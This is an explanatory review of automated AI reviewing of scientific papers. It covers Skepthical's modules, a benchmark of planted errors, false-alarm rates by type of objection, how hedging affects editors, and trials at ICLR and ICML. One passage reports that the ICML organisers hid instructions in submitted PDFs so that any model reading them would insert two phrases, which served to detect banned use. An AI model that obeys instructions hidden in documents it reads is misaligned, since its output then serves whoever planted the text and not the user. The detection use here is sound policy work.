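In the numbers module, two models from different companies independently list numerical statements and quote the passage that contains each one. The module keeps only statements on which both lists agree. A third model then reads each quoted passage without seeing the extracted number and has to report the same number. Python code does the arithmetic, for example by adding up a table column or checking that percentages sum to 100. Another model looks for numerical problems that this procedure misses, and the report marks those findings as not mechanically verified.

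In the mathematics module, one model extracts the central equations and a second checks that the code written to test them matches the paper. The second model also compares definitions and standard results with their usual form, because a derivation can be consistent and still start from a wrong equation. Wolfram's computer algebra software then tests whether the two sides of an equation are equal, and another program checks the units. A model combines the results into a verdict of "pass", "fail" or "uncertain".

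The citations module selects up to ten important statements that rely on earlier work and downloads the cited papers from arXiv. A model is given each statement with the cited paper, told to use nothing else, and asked to choose one of five verdicts, ranging from "supported" to "contradicted" or "unrelated". A second pass checks up to three more statements that look suspicious.

The last module covers general issues, such as a conclusion that contradicts the results. It runs no calculations. Two models write separate reports using a checklist, a third merges the reports, and a fourth reads the paper without a checklist.

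### What the benchmark measured

The 357 errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted in 30 papers fall into the same four types as Skepthical's modules. Each altered copy of a paper contains one error of each type, and each type is subtle in one of the three copies, clear in another and blatant in the third. One numerical error changed the new running time from 4 minutes to 6 but kept the claim of a 200-fold speedup from 13 hours, which would give 3.9 minutes. One citation error changed 14.3%, a figure quoted from an earlier paper, to 16.5%. A reader can confirm that error only by opening the earlier paper or remembering it.

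Eight of the twelve systems were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the coding agent Claude Code, each tested once with a one-sentence prompt and once with Skepthical's detailed instructions. The other four were Skepthical itself and three publicly available reviewers. The table shows the percentage of planted errors caught by some of these systems, first in astrophysics and then in machine learning.

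| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 22 / 29 | 80 / 80 | 74 / 78 | 67 / 69 | 61 / 64 |
| GPT-5.5, detailed | 18 / 58 | 80 / 91 | 76 / 91 | 73 / 84 | 61 / 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 9 / 13 | 56 / 56 | 33 / 40 | 49 / 67 | 37 / 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed | 21 / 58 | 79 / 84 | 55 / 78 | 58 / 69 | 53 / 72 |
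| Claude Code, one sentence | 9 / 16 | 42 / 42 | 19 / 24 | 44 / 56 | 29 / 34 |
| Claude Code, detailed | 27 / 60 | 91 / 87 | 71 / 71 | 56 / 76 | 61 / 73 |
| Skepthical | 47 / 53 | 80 / 91 | 74 / 78 | 82 / 84 | 71 / 77 |

The totals are uncertain by roughly 5 to 9 points, and most figures for single types by 7 to 19 points, so we can conclude little from many of the differences.

The best and worst of the three models were about 50 points apart, and detailed instructions narrowed that gap because they helped the weaker models most. Much of the benefit came from naming the kinds of error to look for. With a 471-word prompt that did little else, GPT-5.5 caught 69% of the errors in astrophysics and 76% in machine learning, rates not significantly different from Skepthical's. Skepthical also combines models from three companies, so its lead over any single model may not be due to its checks.

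Access to tools helped only when the agent used them. Claude Code, which always runs Opus 4.7, had Python, Wolfram's software and access to arXiv under both prompts. With the one-sentence prompt, it wrote no scripts for the astrophysics papers and did worse than Opus 4.7 did without tools. With the detailed instructions, it wrote and ran 21 scripts, and its detection rate doubled. But it never used Wolfram's software or opened a cited paper.

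Skepthical has to open the cited papers, and in astrophysics it caught 47% of the citation errors, while no other system caught more than 27%. In machine learning, three systems that opened no cited papers caught 58% to 60%, slightly more than Skepthical. They did better there partly because 14 of the 45 citation errors were recognisable from general knowledge of the field, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper, compared with 4 of 45 in astrophysics. Zubeldia and colleagues estimate that this explains only about a quarter of the improvement. The models also seem to know the machine learning literature better in general. A correct objection to a citation may therefore come from reading the source or from memory, and memory is likely to fail in fields the model knows less well.

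A module can also get credit for errors that it did not find. In astrophysics, the numbers module's report contained 27 of the 36 numerical errors in Skepthical's full review. The citations module's report contained 11 of the 21 citation errors, and the mathematics module's report contained only 7 of the 31 mathematical errors. Models reading the whole paper reported most of the mathematical errors. Across the three types, only about half of the objections appeared in the report of the module designed to check them, and an editor would need to know which ones.

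### False alarms by type

On the clean copies, the reliability of an objection depended heavily on its type. When Zubeldia and colleagues pooled the results of the systems that use leading models, the judging procedure rejected 3% of general objections as clearly false, compared with 30% of mathematical objections in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. The rejected mathematical objections made up half of all false alarms in both fields.

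This helps explain why one-sentence prompts produce so few false alarms, because models given such prompts raise almost no mathematical or numerical objections. When the 471-word prompt asked for such objections in astrophysics, the share of false objections rose from 1–9% to 17–27% across the three models, and most of the extra false alarms were mathematical. With the much longer detailed instructions, the share was only 3–6%.

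*To Err Is Human*, which searched published AI papers for errors, gives examples of how false alarms arise. In one paper, the text-recognition software dropped a square root, so the model received a correct convergence rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ as $1/n$ and flagged it as an error. An editor can dismiss this false alarm by looking at the PDF. Another paper defined Z as a vector of probabilities, but the model flagged the notation, probably because other papers use that letter for something else.

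### Who decides what is false

The 67% may be too high, because Zubeldia and colleagues used Skepthical's mathematics module to judge the mathematical objections. This module missed most of the planted mathematical errors that the rest of Skepthical found. Checking an equation that someone has pointed out is easier than finding the error, but the module could still reject valid objections. Using it as the judge may also favour Skepthical, whose own mathematical objections have often already passed the same test.

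For general objections, three language models read the paper and voted. Their verdicts correlated at only 0.32 to 0.58, compared with 0.90 or more when the models could consult a record of the planted errors. On detection, a human agreed with the panel in 127 of 132 cases, and in the other five the panel had credited a detection that the human rejected. Nobody compared the panel with a human on false alarms, where the panel is less reliable.

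Zubeldia and colleagues tested whether judges favour reviews by models from their own company and found no sign of it. They point out that this test cannot detect a preference that all the judges share. For example, three models could all accept an objection that ignores a convention of the field. In the study of *Nature*-family papers, specialists rejected 14% to 18% of the AI criticisms, often because they ignored such a convention. The two studies used different papers and defined errors differently, but the 3% for general objections probably measures how often models find such an objection clearly false, more than how often a specialist would.

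*To Err Is Human*, from December 2025, tests a checker that uses GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in papers and then again to remove false alarms. The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper in 2,500 papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and the journal TMLR, and 54% of the flagged mistakes were mathematical. The researchers examined all 316 flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. One confirmed mistake invalidated three of a paper's four main theoretical results. The checker also caught 60% of 90 planted errors. If both rates held for all the papers, the real average would be about 4.7 × 0.832 / 0.60, or 6.5 mistakes per paper.

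That estimate is rough because all 60 papers had at least one flag that the checker rated potentially serious, and planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The researchers who confirmed the flags had also built the checker. They agreed with it less about how serious the mistakes were than about whether the flags were correct. The checker rated 76 of the confirmed mistakes potentially serious and the researchers rated 86 that way, but only 62 received that rating from both.

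### From false-alarm rates to a measured confidence

Rates like these could replace a model's made-up confidence number. Based on its record in astrophysics, a system would print 97% beside a general objection and 70% beside a mathematical one. Both figures are slightly too high, because they count objections that the judges found ambiguous as right, but they would still help an editor with little time. Among 90 general and 10 mathematical objections, about six would be false. Checking the 10 mathematical ones would find three of these on average, while checking 10 at random would find fewer than one.

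Using the same probabilities in machine learning would do harm. The system would print 70% beside mathematical objections of which only 33% were right, giving an expected Brier score of 0.36. Printing 50% beside each one would give a better score, 0.25. The probabilities therefore don't carry over between fields, but the ranking does, since mathematical objections were the least reliable in both.

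The rates of false flags may not carry over to another system in the same field either. In *To Err Is Human*, 53 of the 316 flags were false. If 54% of the flags were mathematical, as in the full set of papers, about 171 were. Even if all 53 false flags were mathematical, that would be 31% of the mathematical flags, less than half the 67% that Zubeldia and colleagues found in machine learning. The model, the instructions, the second pass and the judges all differed, and any of these could explain the gap.

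The share of objections that are false is also higher on papers with fewer real errors, so a rate measured on polished articles would make the system look less reliable than it is on rough drafts.

A journal that wanted to know this rate would have to measure it on its own submissions, with the model and prompt it uses, and repeat the measurement when either changes. To estimate a rate near 67% to within 10 percentage points, it would need verdicts on about 85 mathematical objections, and more if objections to the same paper tend to be right or wrong together. It could collect these verdicts during ordinary use by asking authors to answer each mathematical objection and having a specialist decide the disputed ones.

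## How uncertainty is worded and what editors do with it

A journal that has measured how often a system's objections prove right still has to tell the editor. Most reviews leave editors to infer this from the wording. *The Polite Liar* (2025) points out that a model's internal probabilities can match its accuracy perfectly while its prose contains only unqualified statements. Readers see only the prose, and according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), they read plain statements as confident.

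### One criticism worded three ways

Suppose a paper reports that people who used a sleep app slept better than a comparison group. The trial began with 120 people in each group, but 47 left the app group and only 22 left the comparison group. If the people who gave up on the app were mostly those whose sleep hadn't improved, the remaining users would look better even if the app did nothing.

An automated reviewer could write, "The app's apparent benefit comes from dropout, and the data do not support the main conclusion." With general hedges, this becomes, "The app's apparent benefit may possibly come from dropout, and it seems that the data might not fully support the main conclusion." The second version is more polite, but the editor can't tell whether the reviewer doubts that people dropped out, that the authors ignored them, or that the dropout matters.

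The third version is a record.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The results do not show that the app improves sleep, because far more people left the app group. |
| Type | Methods, missing participants |
| Passage relied on | "We analysed all participants who completed the final questionnaire" (page 6) |
| Checked | 39% left the app group and 18% left the comparison group, according to the counts on page 5. |
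| Could not check | Whether the supplement, which the reviewer did not have, analyses everyone who started; how well the people who left were sleeping |
| Probability that the claim is right | 75%; specialists upheld 30 of 40 earlier objections of this type |

Based on the record, the editor should get the supplement first. If an analysis of all 240 people in the supplement gives the same result, the objection is much weaker. The 75% is based on past verdicts, not on the model's estimate of its own accuracy. But there were only 40 verdicts, so the true rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

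A model should word its advice as carefully as its criticism, because it can be right about a fault and still present one possible remedy as the only one. Ma and colleagues call this error "overstated necessity".

### Why hedging everything is like hedging nothing

A hedge helps an editor find wrong criticisms only if it appears more often on wrong ones than on right ones. In terms of odds,

$$\text{odds that a hedged criticism is wrong} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{hedge} \mid \text{wrong})}{P(\text{hedge} \mid \text{right})}$$

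Suppose 16 of 100 criticisms are wrong. If the reviewer hedges all 100, none, or a random half, each criticism has a 16% chance of being wrong, whether or not it is hedged. But if the reviewer hedges 12 of the wrong criticisms and 8 of the right ones, a hedged criticism has a 60% chance of being wrong and an unhedged one has a 5% chance.

Blanket hedging can still lower an editor's trust in the whole review, which is useful if that trust was too high. One sentence at the top giving the system's error rate would do this better.

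### Whether models hedge in the right places

Research on this question comes from outside peer review and mostly uses test questions with known answers. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected the numbers that people attach to 115 expressions of uncertainty. They then asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to answer questions and express any doubt in such words. They replaced each expression with the number people gave it and averaged the numbers in each answer. These averages separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and test. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, where they did worse than chance. The prompt told the models to hedge and listed the expressions to use, so the experiment doesn't show how they hedge in an ordinary review.

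Duan and colleagues also worked out what each expression means when a particular model uses it. If an expression appears alone in $n$ answers, of which $k$ are right, their method looks for the number $c$ that minimises

$$-k\log c-(n-k)\log(1-c)$$

The minimum is at $c = k/n$, so the expression is assigned the share of answers containing it that were right. The method also moves the estimates for similar expressions closer together, because rare expressions appear in too few answers to give a stable estimate. A journal could estimate such values for its reviewing system in the same way. If specialists upheld 43 of 50 criticisms that contained "may" and 44 of 50 that contained no hedge, editors could safely ignore "may".

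However, such a dictionary may not work for another kind of task. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, estimated 13 models' confidence in each sentence by checking whether repeated answers contradicted it. They tested whether each hedge reflected the same confidence across 11 datasets. GPT-5's average confidence when using a hedge predicted its confidence in new sentences with that hedge to within 11 percentage points on the same dataset, but only to within 26 points on a different one.

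Most models seemed to rank their hedges consistently from one dataset to the next, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. An editor might therefore learn something from whether such a model hedges, but little from whether it chooses "perhaps" or "probably". The study compares hedges with the models' own confidence, which can be wrong.

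Language models assign roughly the same probabilities to words such as "likely" as people do. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to give a probability for each of 11 expressions, and the averages followed human norms closely. The biggest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. Duan and colleagues report much larger differences between models and people, but they inferred meanings from how often the answers were right. The two measures can differ because a model can put "likely" at about 70% when asked and still use it for answers that are right 95% of the time.

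A model given the correct probability may still describe it with the wrong words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models simulated predictions about subjects such as floods, cancer and restaurants. The models chose from seven phrases for how likely the event was and seven for how certain the prediction was. They usually chose the same phrase for the same input, but their choices often contradicted the order of the numbers, as when a model calls a 35% chance "likely" and a 65% chance "unlikely". They did worst at describing how certain the prediction was. Giving them exact summary figures instead of raw samples did not solve the problem. Most of the models were small, but one was GPT-5.4. A reviewing system that has a measured probability should print the number instead of asking a model to put it into words.

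### How readers understand "likely"

Readers interpret the same word as different probabilities, even when it is well chosen. The review article *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* gives the example of one person who takes "likely" to mean at least a 50% chance and another who takes it to mean at least 75%. Readers disagree even more about "possible". According to Petridis and colleagues, earlier studies found that people split into two groups, one putting it near zero and the other near 50%.

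Official scales that define each word numerically help less than one might expect. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reviews research on the scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which the numbers readers gave for neighbouring terms overlapped heavily. Readers also underestimated high probabilities and overestimated low ones. Showing them the conversion table reduced the inconsistency only slightly. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) notes that people often ignore such guidelines.

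### Whether expressed uncertainty reduces over-reliance

The clearest evidence on how people react to hedges again comes from outside peer review. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied a task in which a person describes puzzle pieces and an AI model places them. The person can't see the model's board and has to judge from its messages whether it chose the right piece. The researchers showed 210 people recorded exchanges with GPT-4.1 and asked what they would do about each placement. Different groups saw different versions of the model's messages.

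| Message | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| With a precise description of the chosen piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, with hedges on about half of the wrong placements | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, with hedges where the model's own uncertainty was high | 60.1% | 50.2% |

People could not tell right placements from wrong ones using the original messages. The description alone prevented many errors with almost no downside, because people could compare it with what they had asked for. The quoted passage in a review serves a similar purpose and requires no confidence estimate.

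The hedges in the third row worked very well, but the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to hedge, and no real system has those answers. The hedges in the last row came from the model's own uncertainty. Compared with the description alone, they reduced acceptance of wrong placements by 7 points and of right placements by 18. On this experiment's placements, the model's stated beliefs separated right from wrong no better than chance, so its hedges mostly discouraged people from accepting placements that were right.

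The damage would be greater in a review, where most criticisms are valid. If editors were given 84 valid criticisms and 16 invalid ones and reacted as these participants did, hedges based on the model's own uncertainty would make them reject about 16 more valid criticisms to avoid one more invalid one. Editors know more about papers than the participants knew about the puzzle, so the real numbers would differ, but badly placed hedges clearly do harm.

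More detailed displays of uncertainty can also reduce checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered eight difficult medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which was right on four of them. One group saw no display of uncertainty. The others saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or shading on uncertain words. None of the displays improved participants' accuracy, which was 65.7% without a display and between 61.7% and 64.8% with one.

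The displays did change behaviour. Shading individual words made people agree with the model more often, 73.0% of the time against 67.4% with no display. People who saw a score for each step searched the web on 24.7% of questions, against 34.2% for those who saw no uncertainty display, and clicked fewer links. One participant said the tool had already summarised the key information.

This is a warning for the record format, which also looks thorough and gives a probability for a single claim. The experiment used the model's own scores, which the researchers did not select for quality, so a measured probability might do better. The row that lists what the reviewer could not check may also help, because it gives the editor a specific reason to look further. Neither experiment tested such a row or used editors.

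### How AI text affects human reviewers

An editor may also receive AI text inside a human review. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial of automated feedback to reviewers, which randomly selected about half of the 44,831 reviews at ICLR 2025. A system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 read each selected review, suggested how to make vague comments specific, pointed to parts of the submitted paper that answered the reviewer's questions, and flagged unprofessional remarks. Only the reviewer and the conference's organisers saw the feedback.

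Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group, so the feedback probably raised the revision rate by about 17 percentage points. Two researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version in 89 cases. They saw only reviews by people who had adopted most of the suggestions. Neither average scores nor the acceptance rate changed significantly. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with feedback and 30.8% for the rest.

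The trial did not measure whether the criticisms became more accurate. A reviewer can make an unfounded objection more specific, and it will then look better supported than it is. Thakkar and colleagues designed the system not to add new ideas, but in one of their examples its text ended up in a review. A reviewer had complained that a paper covered only image classification. The system offered two sample questions about extending the method to other visual tasks, and the reviewer pasted both into the review word for word, where an editor would have taken them for the reviewer's own.

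The system had to be certain and able to quote the relevant passage before telling reviewers that they had misread the paper, so it rarely gave this feedback. To avoid false corrections, its designers accepted that it would miss some misunderstandings.

The ICML 2026 organisers tested two policies on reviewers' use of language models. One banned the models entirely. The other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* reports what happened when the organisers randomly moved 1,686 papers to the ban and left 15,191 under the permissive policy.

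| Outcome | Ban | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1–6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence (1–5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average review length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |

Area chairs rated reviews written under the permissive policy 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, but adjusting for review length halved this difference. A second comparison, of reviewers who were randomly assigned to the two policies and had reviewed the same paper, found no difference in quality.

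In a survey with 1,486 responses, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one forbidden use. The organisers had also hidden instructions in the PDFs that made a model insert two phrases into its output. This check flagged only about 1.5% of reviews under the ban, but it led the conference to reject 497 papers by reviewers who had broken the ban.

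The experiment therefore measures the effect of a policy, not of using a model. The detector Pangram classified 48.2% of reviews as human-written among reviewers randomly assigned to the ban and 35.4% among those assigned to the permissive policy, a gap of 13 points. If that gap reflects the real difference in use, the policy's effect on confidence would be about an eighth of the effect of using a model. The experiment then couldn't rule out that using a model raises or lowers a reviewer's confidence by up to about half a level. If the gap was nearer the 69 points that the survey suggests, that limit would fall to about a tenth of a level.

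Calibration could also have worsened while average confidence stayed the same, if reviewers became more confident about their wrong criticisms and less confident about their right ones.

### How much judgement to leave to a model

*Rubrics, Not Vibes* (Turner, Swiatecka-Urban and Krishnan, 2026) argues for structured checks that an institution controls. A model would apply explicit criteria and look for problems in human reviews, such as a score that contradicts the comments or pressure to cite certain papers. People would still judge novelty and feasibility. The best argument for this is that human reviewers agree so little that a paper's fate depends heavily on who reviews it. A fixed list of questions removes some of that dependence. It also stops reviewers from prompting a model in their own way and keeping only the output they like.

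Critics can answer that a consistent judgement may be consistently wrong. If the model misunderstands one kind of statistical analysis, it will make the same mistake when reviewing every paper that uses that analysis. Turner and colleagues themselves warn of automation bias, gaming, and busy reviewers using the tool as an excuse not to read the paper.

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) argues that models should produce evidence before opinions. If a paper claims a gain of half a percentage point on an image-recognition test, a system that imitates reviewers might praise its novelty. A verifying system would rerun the experiment with different random starting points and report whether the gain survives. The editor could inspect that result, but not an impression of the paper's novelty.

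They support this with a simple model. A paper has a scientific value $T$, and a reviewer who relies on impressions makes an error $\Delta$ that is unrelated to it. If $q$ is the weight given to verification, the score is $S = T + (1-q)\Delta$. With $r$ as the variance of $\Delta$ divided by that of $T$, the correlation between score and value is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(1-q)^2\,r}}$$

With $r = 1$, raising $q$ from 0.2 to 0.6 increases the correlation from 0.78 to 0.93. The formula treats every score as a blend of verification and impression. You and colleagues instead describe reviewers who verify some papers and judge the others by impression. The square then disappears from the formula, and the same change in $q$ increases the correlation only from 0.75 to 0.85, so verification helps less than the original formula suggests.

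A more basic objection is that the model assumes verification reveals a paper's value without error. Rerunning code can't show whether a question is worth asking or whether a field requires another control group. Automated checks also make mistakes, and they raised many false mathematical objections in the tests by Zubeldia and colleagues. You and colleagues partly accept this, since they want people to weigh the evidence the system produces.

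Others want no machine judgement in peer review at all. At ICML 2026, authors required reviewers who were barred from using language models for 29.4% of main-track papers. Confidentiality is one concern, but the strongest argument is that a widely used model would repeat its mistake at every journal that used it. Human reviewers make different mistakes, so a paper that one of them misjudges may do better elsewhere. Authors could also rewrite a paper until the model scored it highly, and Baumann and colleagues found that such rewriting can raise scores significantly.

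Models' verdicts have also been poor. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a test in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 papers from a 2017 language-processing conference that had accepted less than a quarter of its submissions. Four of the models accepted nearly all of the papers, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two thirds. These models are now old, and a stricter cut-off would have lowered their acceptance rates, but it might not have rejected the right papers.

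You and colleagues reply that refusing AI is "a strategy for certain defeat", because the number of claims keeps growing while human reviewers' capacity does not. In their model, once claims exceed capacity, doubling the claims halves the share that reviewers can verify. That is a good reason to want help, but it doesn't prove that the help must come from AI. In the same model, a journal could instead limit submissions or recruit more reviewers.

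In the ICML experiment, more than a fifth of the surveyed reviewers under a ban used a model anyway, without the editor's knowledge. The ban still reduced use, and better enforcement might reduce it further. A journal could also ban machine verdicts but allow mechanical checks. For the sleep paper, it could let the system count how many people left each group but not print the 75%.
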